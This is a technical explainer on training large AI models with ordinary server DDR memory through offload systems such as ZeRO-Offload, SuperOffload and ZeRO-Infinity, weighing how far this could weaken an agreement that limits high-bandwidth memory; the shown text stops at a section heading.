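# Training Large AI Models on Ordinary Server Memory: Host-Memory Offload, CXL Pooling and the Reach of Memory Controls

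## What training stores, and why DDR matters to a memory agreement

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). They need memory close by, and the leading ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. Few companies can make HBM, so an international agreement might limit AI training partly by limiting HBM.

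Practically every server and PC uses DDR, a different kind of DRAM that comes on plug-in modules and connects to the machine's main processor, the CPU. If developers can train large models on DDR, a limit on HBM alone leaves a gap. The size of that gap depends on what training keeps in memory and how quickly the processor needs it back.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. Each step begins with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the accelerator runs the batch through the layers in order, multiplying each layer's input by that layer's weights and passing the result to the next layer. It then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures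 the error.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For every parameter, it computes a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. This calculation needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters, and the next training step begins.

The usual optimizer for large models is Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. With gradient $g$, parameter $\theta$ and learning rate $\eta$, and leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it computes

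$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The average $m$ (the momentum) smooths the gradient over recent steps. The average $v$ (the variance) tracks the gradient's typical size, so that parameters with large gradients don't take oversized steps. Adam uses both averages again at the next step, so it stores two extra numbers for every parameter.

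The optimizer update takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter for each batch. The forward and backward passes take about six operations per parameter for each token, and a batch has thousands or millions of tokens. The optimizer therefore accounts for most of the stored data but almost none of the computation, which makes it the obvious first thing to move off the accelerator.

### Bytes per parameter

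Accelerators run fastest on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. Developers therefore use mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes and 32-bit numbers (4 bytes) for the update. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises the memory this takes with the Adam optimizer. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, and 4 each for a 32-bit copy of the weight, the momentum and the variance. Together these are called the model states, and they take 16 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) gives the same count, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses 16 bytes as its convention.

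Training keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits because rounding at lower precision can erase small updates. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. After a hundred such updates, the BF16 weight would still be 1, while a 32-bit copy would have reached 1.1.

Other papers give 12 or 20 bytes. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 12 because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights. It counts the weights and gradients at 16 bits and only Adam's averages at 32 bits, although its title describes the training as "full precision". *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) counts 20 because it includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients.

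| Bytes held for each parameter | 12-byte layout | 16-byte layout | 20-byte layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 32-bit momentum and variance | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | – | 4 | 4 |
| 32-bit gradient | – | – | 4 |
| Model states for 100 billion parameters | 1.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 2.0 TB |

Going from 16 to 12 bytes per parameter changes the training itself, because small updates can get lost. Going from 16 to 20 mostly reflects how the system manages memory, since a system that converts gradients to 32 bits a slice at a time never holds a full extra copy of them.

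*ZeRO-Infinity* gives a memory figure for a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which allows a check. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, has about $12 \times n \times h^2$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of layers and $h$ is the width of each. This model therefore has 100.7 billion parameters, which take up 2.01 TB at 20 bytes each. The paper lists 1.83 TB, which is the same quantity in binary units.

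Nvidia's H200, a GPU from 2024, has 141 GB of HBM. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model needs twelve of them before it processes any training text, although its 16-bit weights alone would fit on two. A single server with 2 TB of DDR could hold all of it. In Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem*, the electrical engineer Keren Bergman said the memory close to the processor is one or two orders of magnitude smaller than large models need, which fits this example.

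Large developers mostly solve the problem by spreading model states over many accelerators, as the original ZeRO method was designed to do. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, which is only 16 GB per GPU when split across 1,024 GPUs. A developer with thousands of HBM accelerators therefore has little need of DDR for capacity. Developers need it when they have few accelerators, or accelerators with little fast memory, which is the situation an HBM control is meant to create.

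### Activations and checkpointing

Model states have a fixed size, but activations grow with the batch. The *ZeRO* paper's example is GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion parameters require 24 GB of model states. Training it in batches of 32 sequences, each about a thousand tokens long, produces about 60 GB of activations.

Activation checkpointing reduces activation memory by saving only some of the activations, typically the input to each block of layers, and discarding the rest. When the backward pass reaches a block, the accelerator reruns that block's forward pass from the saved input. For GPT-2, this reduces activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by 33%. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass increases a training step from three units of computation to four.

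For the 100-billion-parameter model, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the size of the checkpoints as

$$2 \times \text{sequences} \times \text{tokens per sequence} \times h \times n / c$$

bytes, where $c$ is the number of blocks between checkpoints. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a checkpoint at every block, that is 54 GB, against roughly 2.2 TB for the full set of activations. The checkpoints fit in one H200's HBM. The model states don't, by a wide margin, and this is why most of the systems that use server memory concentrate on moving model states. Checkpointing does have a side effect for them, since the accelerator must read every layer's weights one more time in each step.

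Training also uses memory for temporary buffers and loses some to fragmentation (free space in pieces too small to use), so sums like the ones above are lower bounds. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

### The tiers of memory

Computers use several kinds of memory, and those with more capacity are generally slower. SRAM is on the processor chip. GDDR is on the circuit board around the GPU in gaming and workstation graphics cards. LPDDR is low-power DRAM that was first used in phones and that Nvidia now also attaches to its server CPUs. Flash is the storage in solid-state drives.

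Most of the capacities and bandwidths below come from Yuan and colleagues' figures for servers with Nvidia's H200 and GH200. The GB200 figures come from *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), and the GDDR row uses Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

| Tier | Capacity | Bandwidth | Rough price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | 50–112 MB | about 80 TB/s | part of the processor |
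| HBM | 141 GB (H200), 192 GB (GB200) | 4.8 TB/s, 8 TB/s | $24–44 (HBM4, forecast for 2027) |
| GDDR | 32 GB (RTX 5090) | 1.8 TB/s | no comparable estimate |
| LPDDR | 480 GB (GH200) | 0.4–0.5 TB/s | $6–8 (before most of the 2026 price rise) |
| DDR | 2–4 TB per server | about 0.2 TB/s | $13–15 (contract, February 2026), about $19 (retail, October 2026) |
| Flash | 10 TB and more | 0.005–0.014 TB/s | about $0.28 (retail, September 2026) |

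The DDR bandwidth is somewhat low for a new server. One DDR5-5600 module moves 8 bytes 5.6 billion times a second, or 45 GB/s, so a CPU with twelve memory channels could in theory reach about 540 GB/s, which is still a ninth of an H200's HBM bandwidth.

The prices are less certain than the rest. HBM makers sell under confidential contracts, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* dataset describes every public figure for HBM as an analyst's estimate. The table's HBM price is converted from a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The DDR contract price is from GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026), which also put the spot price, for buyers without a contract, at $34 to $39 per GB for the same 64 GB server modules. The retail price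 is for a desktop kit in MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*, and the flash price is for a 4 TB drive in Burke, Williams and Thang's *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (2026).

Papers on offload (keeping part of the training data in server memory) often start from the premise that DDR is far cheaper than HBM. Yuan and colleagues write that it costs roughly a tenth as much per byte, but their table lists about $20 for HBM and $5 to $12 for DDR, which supports a factor of two to four. The 2026 memory shortage has since narrowed even that gap. HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that by the second quarter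 HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make.

Current DRAM prices may not last. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to level off in 2027 and fall in 2028, while memory makers expect a longer shortage. Either way, DDR could be a concern under an HBM control even if it stays expensive, because a developer who can't get HBM at all would presumably pay $20 or $40 per GB for a substitute that worked.

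### Capacity and bandwidth

Capacity is how much data a memory holds, and bandwidth is how much it can deliver per second. The table shows that DDR has far more capacity than HBM but far less bandwidth, so an argument that DDR can replace HBM may hold for capacity but not for bandwidth.

HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection to the processor, so the signals on each wire needn't be especially fast. Patel and colleagues count over a thousand wires between a single HBM3E stack and the processor next to it, while a DDR module has 64 data lines. Micron, which makes HBM, gives a bandwidth of over 2.8 TB/s for its HBM4, about as much as sixty DDR5-5600 modules. The same design limits capacity, because the stacks have to sit right against the edges of the processor, where space is limited.

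A single H200 would take around 3 seconds to read all 200 GB of the 100-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights from server DDR, compared with 0.04 seconds from HBM. Reading from DDR is slower because the data has to travel over PCIe, the standard link between a server's CPU and its expansion cards. The current generation of PCIe carries 128 GB/s counting both directions, or about 64 GB/s each way.

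Whether the 3-second transfer matters depends on how much work the GPU does with the weights. A forward pass does about two operations per parameter per token, and an H200 peaks at nearly $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second. With one sequence of 1,024 tokens, the computation takes 0.2 seconds and the GPU is idle more than 90% of the time. With 32 sequences, it takes 6.6 seconds, and the GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it works on the current one, so the transfer causes no delay. The difference is in arithmetic intensity, the computation done per byte moved, and *ZeRO-Infinity* bases a formula for training efficiency on it. A bigger batch raises the arithmetic intensity of weight transfers because it adds computation without adding weights to move.

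Activations don't behave this way, because they grow with the batch. The accelerator produces them, writes out whatever doesn't fit in its SRAM, and reads it back for the next operation. Checkpointing shortens their time in memory but doesn't remove this traffic. For the batch of 32 sequences, writing and rereading the full 2.2 TB of activations once takes 0.9 seconds at the H200's HBM bandwidth. At 200 GB/s it takes 22 seconds, over three times as long as the computation. This crude estimate probably overstates DDR's disadvantage, because software that fuses several operations into one keeps much of the traffic on the chip, and newer servers have faster DDR. Still, slow memory is a much smaller problem for weights, which the accelerator can fetch ahead of time and use on many tokens, than for the working data it reads and writes constantly.

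### Why HBM looks controllable and DDR doesn't

Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at a globally competitive scale, in a handful of facilities in East Asia, according to the RAND primer *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026).

HBM manufacturing is hard to copy. The maker drills vertical connections through each DRAM chip, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base chip and bonds every layer. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, all twelve bonds in a stack succeed only 89% of the time. The finished stack then needs advanced packaging to join it to a processor, because an ordinary circuit board can't carry that many wires. HBM goes only to the few companies that build accelerators, and they depend on it heavily. The research group Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of component spending on AI chips from the four largest designers at the end of 2025.

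The same three companies dominate both HBM and DDR. Their shares in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) add up to 87% of all DRAM revenue, including HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. DDR differs from HBM in the rest of the market, where Nanya, Winbond and PSMC sell conventional DRAM from older production lines. China's CXMT was the world's fastest-growing DRAM supplier in the second quarter, with revenue up 716% in a year, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows*. CXMT already makes DDR in volume and is also working on HBM, so HBM's concentration isn't permanent.

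The larger obstacle is probably that DDR has so many buyers. Anyone can order a module from an online shop, the modules are interchangeable, and the world's servers and PCs already contain a huge stock of them. A regulator tracking HBM has to watch only a few factories and chip designers, while tracking DDR the same way would involve most of the computer industry.

An HBM limit could even increase the supply of DDR. Both are made from DRAM wafers, and HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, according to a Micron executive cited in Rojas (2026), *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. If memory makers responded by switching that capacity back to DDR, they would produce about three gigabytes of DDR for each gigabyte of HBM they gave up.

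### Two ways for DDR to replace HBM

DDR can serve as a second tier behind the faster memory attached directly to the accelerator. The accelerator computes out of its own HBM or GDDR and fetches model states from the server's DDR as it needs them. DDR then replaces HBM's capacity, while the device memory still provides the bandwidth. The 100-billion-parameter model that needed twelve H200s to hold it might train on one H200 and a server with enough DDR. But one GPU does a twelfth of the computation per second, so training takes at least twelve times as long. Offloading to DDR would therefore seriously weaken an agreement that relied on scarce HBM to keep models small, but would do much less damage to one that relied on it to limit the number of fast accelerators. GDDR complicates this, because a GDDR card in a server full of DDR uses no HBM.

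The other possibility is that DDR is the only memory outside the chip. It then has to replace HBM's bandwidth as well, with only on-chip SRAM to help, and carry all the off-chip traffic, including activations. If large models can train this way at close to normal speed, an HBM control doesn't prevent the training, and an agreement would have to cover DDR too or limit the processors directly. If they train at a tenth of normal speed, a developer without HBM needs ten times as many processors to finish the same run in the same time, and the HBM control still achieves much of its purpose.

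## ZeRO-Offload and its successors: the optimizer in server memory

The least demanding way to use DDR as a second tier is to move only the optimizer there. Jie Ren, Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues presented a system that does this, *ZeRO-Offload*, at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in July 2021. The GPU still runs the forward and backward passes, but the server's DDR holds Adam's averages and the 32-bit weights, and the CPU updates the weights. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, still call it the most widely used offload system, and papers on newer systems generally use it as their baseline.

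### Why the update suits a CPU

CPUs are far slower than GPUs at arithmetic. The ZeRO-Offload team ran its tests on Nvidia's DGX-2, a server with sixteen V100 GPUs. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of the server's CPU at about a sixtieth of a single V100's. If that CPU did a tenth of the forward and backward passes, it would need about six times as long for that share as the GPU needs for the whole.

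The optimizer's work, by contrast, doesn't grow with the batch, so a slow processor can keep up if the batch is large enough.

The bandwidth of DDR memory sets the speed of the update. For each parameter, the CPU reads 14 bytes (the 16-bit gradient, the 32-bit weight and the two averages) and writes 14 (the new weight and averages, plus a 16-bit copy of the weight for the GPU). For 10 billion parameters, that is 280 GB of traffic. At the 100 GB/s that Lian and colleagues give for the DGX-2's CPU memory, this takes 2.8 seconds, whereas the arithmetic alone would take less than a tenth of a second. This delay is tolerable because the traffic occurs once per step and stays between the CPU and its own memory, off the slower PCIe link.

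### Four bytes per parameter

Some data has to cross PCIe. *ZeRO-Offload* represents a training step as a graph of operations and stored data, in which each edge carries a known number of bytes. It looks for the cut between GPU and CPU that moves the fewest bytes. The graph contains a loop, because gradients go from the backward pass to the optimizer and updated weights go from the optimizer to the next forward pass. Any cut through a loop crosses it at least twice. The edges with the least data carry 16-bit numbers, at 2 bytes per parameter, so any split must move at least 4 bytes per parameter in each step.

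ZeRO-Offload moves 4 bytes per parameter. The GPU sends 16-bit gradients to the CPU, which does the update in 32 bits and sends back 16-bit weights. Storing the optimizer states in DDR but updating on the GPU would move 24 bytes per parameter, six times as much, because the 32-bit weights and both averages would have to travel in and out.

Several ways of splitting the work between GPU and CPU reach the minimum transfer of 4 bytes per parameter, and ZeRO-Offload uses the one that frees the most GPU memory. Of the 16 bytes of model states per parameter, only the 2-byte weight stays on the GPU. The GPU sends gradients to server memory in small groups as the backward pass produces them, so it needs only a small buffer for them, and much of the transfer overlaps with computation.

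For a 10-billion-parameter model, this means 20 GB out and 20 GB back. The DGX-2's PCIe link carries 16 GB/s in each direction, so each transfer takes about 1.25 seconds. ZeRO-Offload reached 40 TFLOPS (40 trillion operations per second) on a V100 at this model size. At that speed, the forward and backward passes for a step of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens take 49 seconds. The transfers and the optimizer update together take about 5 seconds, so moving the optimizer to DDR would lengthen the step by only about a tenth, even if none of that work overlapped with the passes.

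This comparison generalises. Let $M$ be the number of parameters, $B$ the number of tokens per step, $F$ the combined speed of the GPUs and $W$ the combined bandwidth of the CPUs' memory. Then

$$\frac{\text{time for the CPU update}}{\text{time for the GPU passes}} = \frac{28M/W}{6MB/F} = \frac{14F}{3BW}$$

If every token uses every parameter, which isn't true of all models, $M$ cancels out, so the update doesn't become a relatively bigger burden as models grow. Adding servers of the same kind doesn't change the ratio either, because it raises $F$ and $W$ by the same factor.

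Batch size strongly affects how much optimizer offload slows training. For example, on a server with eight H200s that each sustain 400 TFLOPS and DDR that delivers 500 GB/s in total, the optimizer update would take less than 1% as long as the GPUs' forward and backward passes with a batch of 4 million tokens, which is ordinary for a large model. With 8,192 tokens, it would take more than three times as long as the passes. Optimizer offload therefore slows training least in large-batch pre-training, and most of the later research is about making it work for small batches too.

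### CPU-Adam and the delayed update

PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, already had a version of Adam for CPUs, but it took nearly 15 seconds to update 10 billion parameters on the test machine. ZeRO-Offload replaced it with CPU-Adam, which took 2.6 seconds. CPU-Adam uses vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, and runs on many cores in parallel. It also copies each finished block of weights to the GPU while it computes the next one. That time is close to the 2.8 seconds estimated above from memory bandwidth, so better code probably could not have made it much faster.

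With a small batch, even 2.6 seconds can exceed the time the GPU spends on its own work. ZeRO-Offload has an optional delayed update for this case. While the CPU applies the gradients from step 100, the GPU runs step 101 with weights that don't yet include them. The GPU waits only if the CPU takes longer than a whole step, but every gradient takes effect one step late.

Stale weights do the most harm early in training, when gradients change quickly, so the team turned on the delay only after the first few dozen steps. In tests with eight sequences per GPU, the delay raised throughput by 12% to 59%. The loss fell slightly more slowly at first and then caught up with normal training. This is decent evidence that the delay does little harm for models of that size, but it still changes the training, and a developer planning an expensive run might prefer to avoid it.

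*To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) still uses the technique, but only for a model's vocabulary table, which holds the numbers that represent each token. The table covers 21 languages and stays in CPU memory, and the GPU fetches only the rows it needs. The round trip took longer than the GPU's step in only one configuration, a 2.5-billion-parameter model with the smaller of two batch sizes. In that configuration, a simple CPU update alone took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds, while the GPU's step took 1.6 seconds.

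### What ZeRO-Offload achieved in 2021

On a single V100 with 32 GB of HBM, ZeRO-Offload could train models of up to 13 billion parameters, while PyTorch alone ran out of memory above 1.4 billion. The model states for 13 billion parameters take up 208 GB, of which only the 26 GB of 16-bit weights stayed in HBM and the other 182 GB went to DDR. At 10 billion parameters, the V100 reached 40 TFLOPS, compared with 30 TFLOPS for PyTorch on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The larger model ran faster partly because moving the optimizer out of HBM left room for larger batches.

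The team's DGX-2 had 512 GB of HBM across its GPUs and 1.5 TB of DDR4. Combining ZeRO-Offload with model parallelism, which splits each layer's weights between GPUs, let the team train models of over 70 billion parameters, whose model states take 1.1 TB. Model parallelism alone ran out of memory at less than a quarter of that size.

The team also measured near-linear scaling up to 128 GPUs. Each GPU sends only its own slice of the gradients, and the CPUs update the slices in parallel, so the total traffic between GPUs and CPUs stays constant as the cluster grows. But at 64 and 128 GPUs, training was faster with ZeRO-2, which splits gradients and optimizer states between GPUs and keeps everything in HBM. This makes sense because, with a 10-billion-parameter model split across 64 GPUs, each GPU's share of the gradients and optimizer states is only about 2 GB, so there is little to gain from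 moving it.

ZeRO-Offload's main limit is that every GPU has to hold all the 16-bit weights, unless model parallelism splits them up. Because of this limit, Lian and colleagues could not use it to train models larger than 20 billion parameters, even on 16 newer GPUs with 96 GB of HBM each. DeepSpeed (2021), the open-source training library that includes ZeRO-Offload, soon added a version that also moves the parameters out of the GPU and fits models three times as large.

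Even with the weights in HBM, the savings would matter for a memory control. The 100-billion-parameter model would need two H200s instead of twelve, with 82 GB left for activations, though two H200s would have only a sixth of the computing power.

### SuperOffload and the idle GPU

GPUs have sped up much more than CPUs since then. The V100 had about 60 times the peak speed of the DGX-2's CPU. Nvidia's GH200 puts a Hopper GPU and an Arm-based Grace CPU in the same package, and the GPU has 330 times the peak speed of the CPU. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on the GH200, the GPU was idle for 40% to 50% of each step.

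Much of the idle time comes from two safety checks. Training software usually clips gradients, scaling them all down if their combined size exceeds a threshold. It also looks for infinities and other invalid numbers, and skips the update if it finds any. Both checks need every gradient, so the CPU can't start the update until the backward pass has finished. The GPU then can't start the next forward pass until the updated weights have come back.

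SuperOffload, built by Lian and colleagues, avoids the wait by updating parameters before the checks finish. The CPU updates each group of parameters as soon as its gradients arrive, while the GPU is still computing gradients for earlier layers. The checks run in the background during the next forward pass. If the gradients were too large, the software undoes the update and repeats it with clipped gradients. If it finds invalid numbers, it drops the step. The result is the same as in ordinary training, unlike with ZeRO-Offload's delayed update.

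This works only if rollbacks are rare. Lian and colleagues tested this by training a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 GH200s for 80,000 steps. Rollbacks were frequent in the first 1,000 steps, but only 93 occurred in the remaining 79,000. At about 2 seconds each, those 93 took about three minutes.

Even with speculation, the GPU would have to wait at the end of the backward pass. That pass finishes with the model's first layers, which the next forward pass needs immediately, so the GPU would have no work to do while their gradients went to the CPU and their weights came back. SuperOffload therefore keeps the optimizer states for the last few groups (buckets) of gradients in HBM and updates them on the GPU while the CPU finishes the others. The buckets are 64 MB each, because the link between the two processors reaches full speed only with transfers of about that size.

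Two smaller changes depend more on the GH200's hardware. Lian and colleagues rewrote CPU-Adam for the Grace CPU, which cut the time to update 8 billion parameters from 0.77 to 0.61 seconds. They also move gradients and weights as 32-bit numbers. This doubles the traffic to 8 bytes per parameter, but the GPU converts between formats so much faster than the CPU that the whole operation takes about half as long. On PCIe, where the link is the bottleneck, the extra traffic would probably add more time than the faster conversion saves.

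Lian and colleagues measured the effect of each change by adding them one at a time while training a 5-billion-parameter model on one GH200:

| Change, added in turn | Throughput (TFLOPS) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, similar to ZeRO-Offload | 116 | – |
| Adam rewritten for the Grace CPU | 128 | 10% |
| 32-bit transfers, with conversion on the GPU | 144 | 13% |
| Speculative updates | 209 | 45% |
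| Last buckets updated on the GPU | 239 | 14% |

On one GH200, SuperOffload trains models of up to 25 billion parameters, compared with 15 billion for ZeRO-Offload and 3.5 billion without offload. Its throughput is twice ZeRO-Offload's on average and up to 2.5 times as high.

More surprisingly, it beats training entirely on the GPU by up to 67%. Moving the optimizer states off the GPU leaves room for the activations of a larger batch and often removes the need for checkpointing, which adds about a third to the computation. The CPU also does most of the update. But the 67% is for one GPU with very little memory to spare. Lian and colleagues report smaller gains over methods that spread the model states across several GPUs, up to 46% over ZeRO-2 and 37% over ZeRO-3, which also splits the weights.

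The 175-billion-parameter test also shows that a system with enough memory to train a model can still take years to do so. GPT-3, which is the same size, took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. At 239 TFLOPS each, sixteen GH200s would need about 2.6 years for the same run.

SuperOffload provides only limited evidence about servers with DDR memory. The GH200's host memory is LPDDR5X, which delivers 500 GB/s, and its link to the GPU carries 900 GB/s counting both directions, about seven times as much as current PCIe. Speculative updates change the schedule, so they should also help in an ordinary server, but probably by less than the full 2.5 times. A memory rule that named only DDR modules would not cover the GH200's LPDDR, which manufacturers attach directly to the board.

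Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence for PCIe servers. When they trained GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload, GPU utilisation averaged 63%, compared with over 80% when everything stayed on the GPU. Their system, MemFerry, lets the GPU compute some layers by reading their weights directly from host memory while it copies in the weights of others. Direct reading suits large layers that need little computation, such as the vocabulary table. On V100 and A100 GPUs, MemFerry was 1.32 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average and 1.68 times at best. A variant that writes gradients directly to host memory fits models up to 1.52 times as large.

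Yao and colleagues also adapted MemFerry to Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 Huawei accelerators to 192 CPUs. Because the link between each accelerator and its CPU has limited bandwidth, they sent part of the data through neighbouring accelerators. This reduced the time per step by up to 20.7% compared with DeepSpeed, so the technique doesn't depend on Nvidia's hardware.

*ZenFlow* (2025) reduces the idle time by having the GPU immediately update the parameters with the most important gradients, while the CPU adds up the remaining gradients over several steps before applying them. This cuts both the traffic and the CPU's work, but like the delayed update, it departs from standard training.

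### Large-scale training in 2026

The tests so far mostly used between one and a few dozen GPUs. Megatron Core, Nvidia's open-source training software, is for clusters of up to thousands. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a memory breakdown for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the experts. Each token uses just 37 billion parameters, but the system has to store all 685 billion. On 256 GPUs, with no memory-saving techniques beyond splitting the model, each GPU would need:

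| Stored data | Memory per GPU | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, and gradients | 36.4 GB | 18% |
| 32-bit weights and optimizer states | 32.1 GB | 16% |
| Activations | 131.0 GB | 66% |
| Total | 199.5 GB | 100% |

The optimizer's share of each GPU's memory is small because the optimizer state is split across the GPUs. At 12 bytes per parameter, 685 billion parameters need 8.2 TB, which comes to 32.1 GB per GPU when split 256 ways. The optimizer was the obvious thing to move to server memory when training on one GPU, but in a large cluster, activations take up four times as much space as the optimizer does.

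Megatron Core's state offload also works differently from ZeRO-Offload. It runs the update on the GPU, then keeps the 32-bit weights and optimizer states in host memory until just before the next update. This frees 15 to 20 GB per GPU and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. NVIDIA's figures for batch size and throughput on its GB200 chips imply that a step takes about 33 seconds, so the offload lengthens it by well under 1%. Each GPU moves 30 to 40 GB over the link per step, whereas ZeRO-Offload's split would move only about 11 GB. The step is long enough and the link fast enough that the extra traffic adds little time, and NVIDIA avoids the slow CPU update.

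Nvidia uses state offload for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, which has the same kind of fast link to LPDDR as the GH200. It doesn't list state offload among the optimisations for the H100, which connects to its host over PCIe. Nvidia attributes the choice partly to the GB200's faster link. Cluster size probably matters too, since the H100 configuration has 1,024 GPUs and stores Adam's averages in 16 bits, which leaves only about 5 GB of optimizer data on each GPU.

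PCIe wouldn't rule out the technique. Moving 20 GB out and back at 64 GB/s each way takes about 0.6 seconds, or 2% of a 33-second step, even if none of it overlaps with computation. Network traffic may compete for the same PCIe lanes, so the transfer could take longer, but ordinary DDR looks good enough. The bigger limitation is that the technique replaces only 15 to 20 GB of HBM, at most a tenth of the 199.5 GB that each GPU would otherwise need.

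Megatron Core can also move activations to host memory. Many activations sit unused between the forward and backward passes, so the software copies them out after the forward pass has used them and brings them back shortly before the backward pass needs them. The GPU therefore doesn't have to compute directly from DDR, which would be far too slow. For DeepSeek-V3, this cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB per GPU and lowered throughput by 1.6%. With Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, the freed memory let Nvidia stop splitting layers between GPUs, which reduced communication and made training 15% faster.

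Optimizer states become a problem again when a developer trains a very large model on few GPUs. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes such a reinforcement learning run with GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Half of the run's 64 GB300 GPUs generated attempts and the other half trained the model. The median step took 263 seconds. Each of the 32 training GPUs had to store 279 GB of 32-bit weights and optimizer states, more than its HBM could hold.

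RadixArk streamed this data piece by piece from solid-state drives inside each server and updated it on the GPU. Host memory would have been faster, but there was probably not enough of it. With four GPUs, each server would have needed 1.1 TB for the optimizer data, and the two Grace CPUs in a standard GB300 server have about 960 GB of LPDDR in total. A conventional server with 2 TB of DDR would have had enough room, but a slower link to the GPUs.

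## ZeRO-Infinity: the whole model outside the GPU

ZeRO-Offload normally keeps all the 16-bit weights in each GPU's HBM, so the memory of one GPU limits the model's size. In April 2021, several of the same Microsoft researchers presented ZeRO-Infinity, which removes this limit because it can keep all the model states in server memory or on flash drives. Each GPU then holds only the weights it is about to use and the activations it is working on.

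DeepSpeed had released a simpler version a month earlier, ZeRO-3 Offload, which uses server memory but not flash. With 1.5 TB of DDR, it could train models of over 40 billion parameters on a single 32 GB V100. It was 2.3 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload on a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest that both could train.

### Loading through every link at once

Moving the weights out of HBM makes PCIe the obvious bottleneck. A V100 in a DGX-2 can read from server memory at about 12 GB/s in practice, compared with up to 900 GB/s from its own HBM. Earlier versions of ZeRO would have made this worse because they assigned each parameter to a single GPU. That GPU would fetch the parameter over its PCIe link and broadcast it to the other GPUs, whose links would be idle.

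ZeRO-Infinity cuts every weight matrix into as many slices as there are GPUs. When a layer is needed, all the GPUs fetch their slices at the same time, each over its own link. They then perform an all-gather, in which each GPU sends its slice to all the others over the faster links between GPUs. Each GPU then has the whole layer, which it uses and discards.

On one DGX-2, this raises the loading speed from 12 to 48 GB/s. The gain is only fourfold because the sixteen GPUs share PCIe capacity. Each additional server adds 48 GB/s, so 64 servers can read over 3 TB/s from their combined DDR.

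The trillion-parameter model that Rajbhandari and colleagues tested has about 15.7 GB of 16-bit weights in each layer. Loading one layer would take 1.3 seconds over a single link, 0.33 seconds with one DGX-2 and 0.01 seconds with 32. But the all-gather must still deliver nearly all of the 15.7 GB to every GPU. At 70 GB/s, a typical speed between GPUs in that cluster, this takes 0.22 seconds however many servers there are. In a large cluster, the links between GPUs therefore slow loading more than DDR does.

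Gradients take the same route in reverse. The GPUs add up their gradients so that each has the total for its own slice, and each then sends that slice to server memory over its own link. With an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, this made the backward pass nearly twice as fast as with ZeRO-Offload.

### Prefetching, tiling and flash

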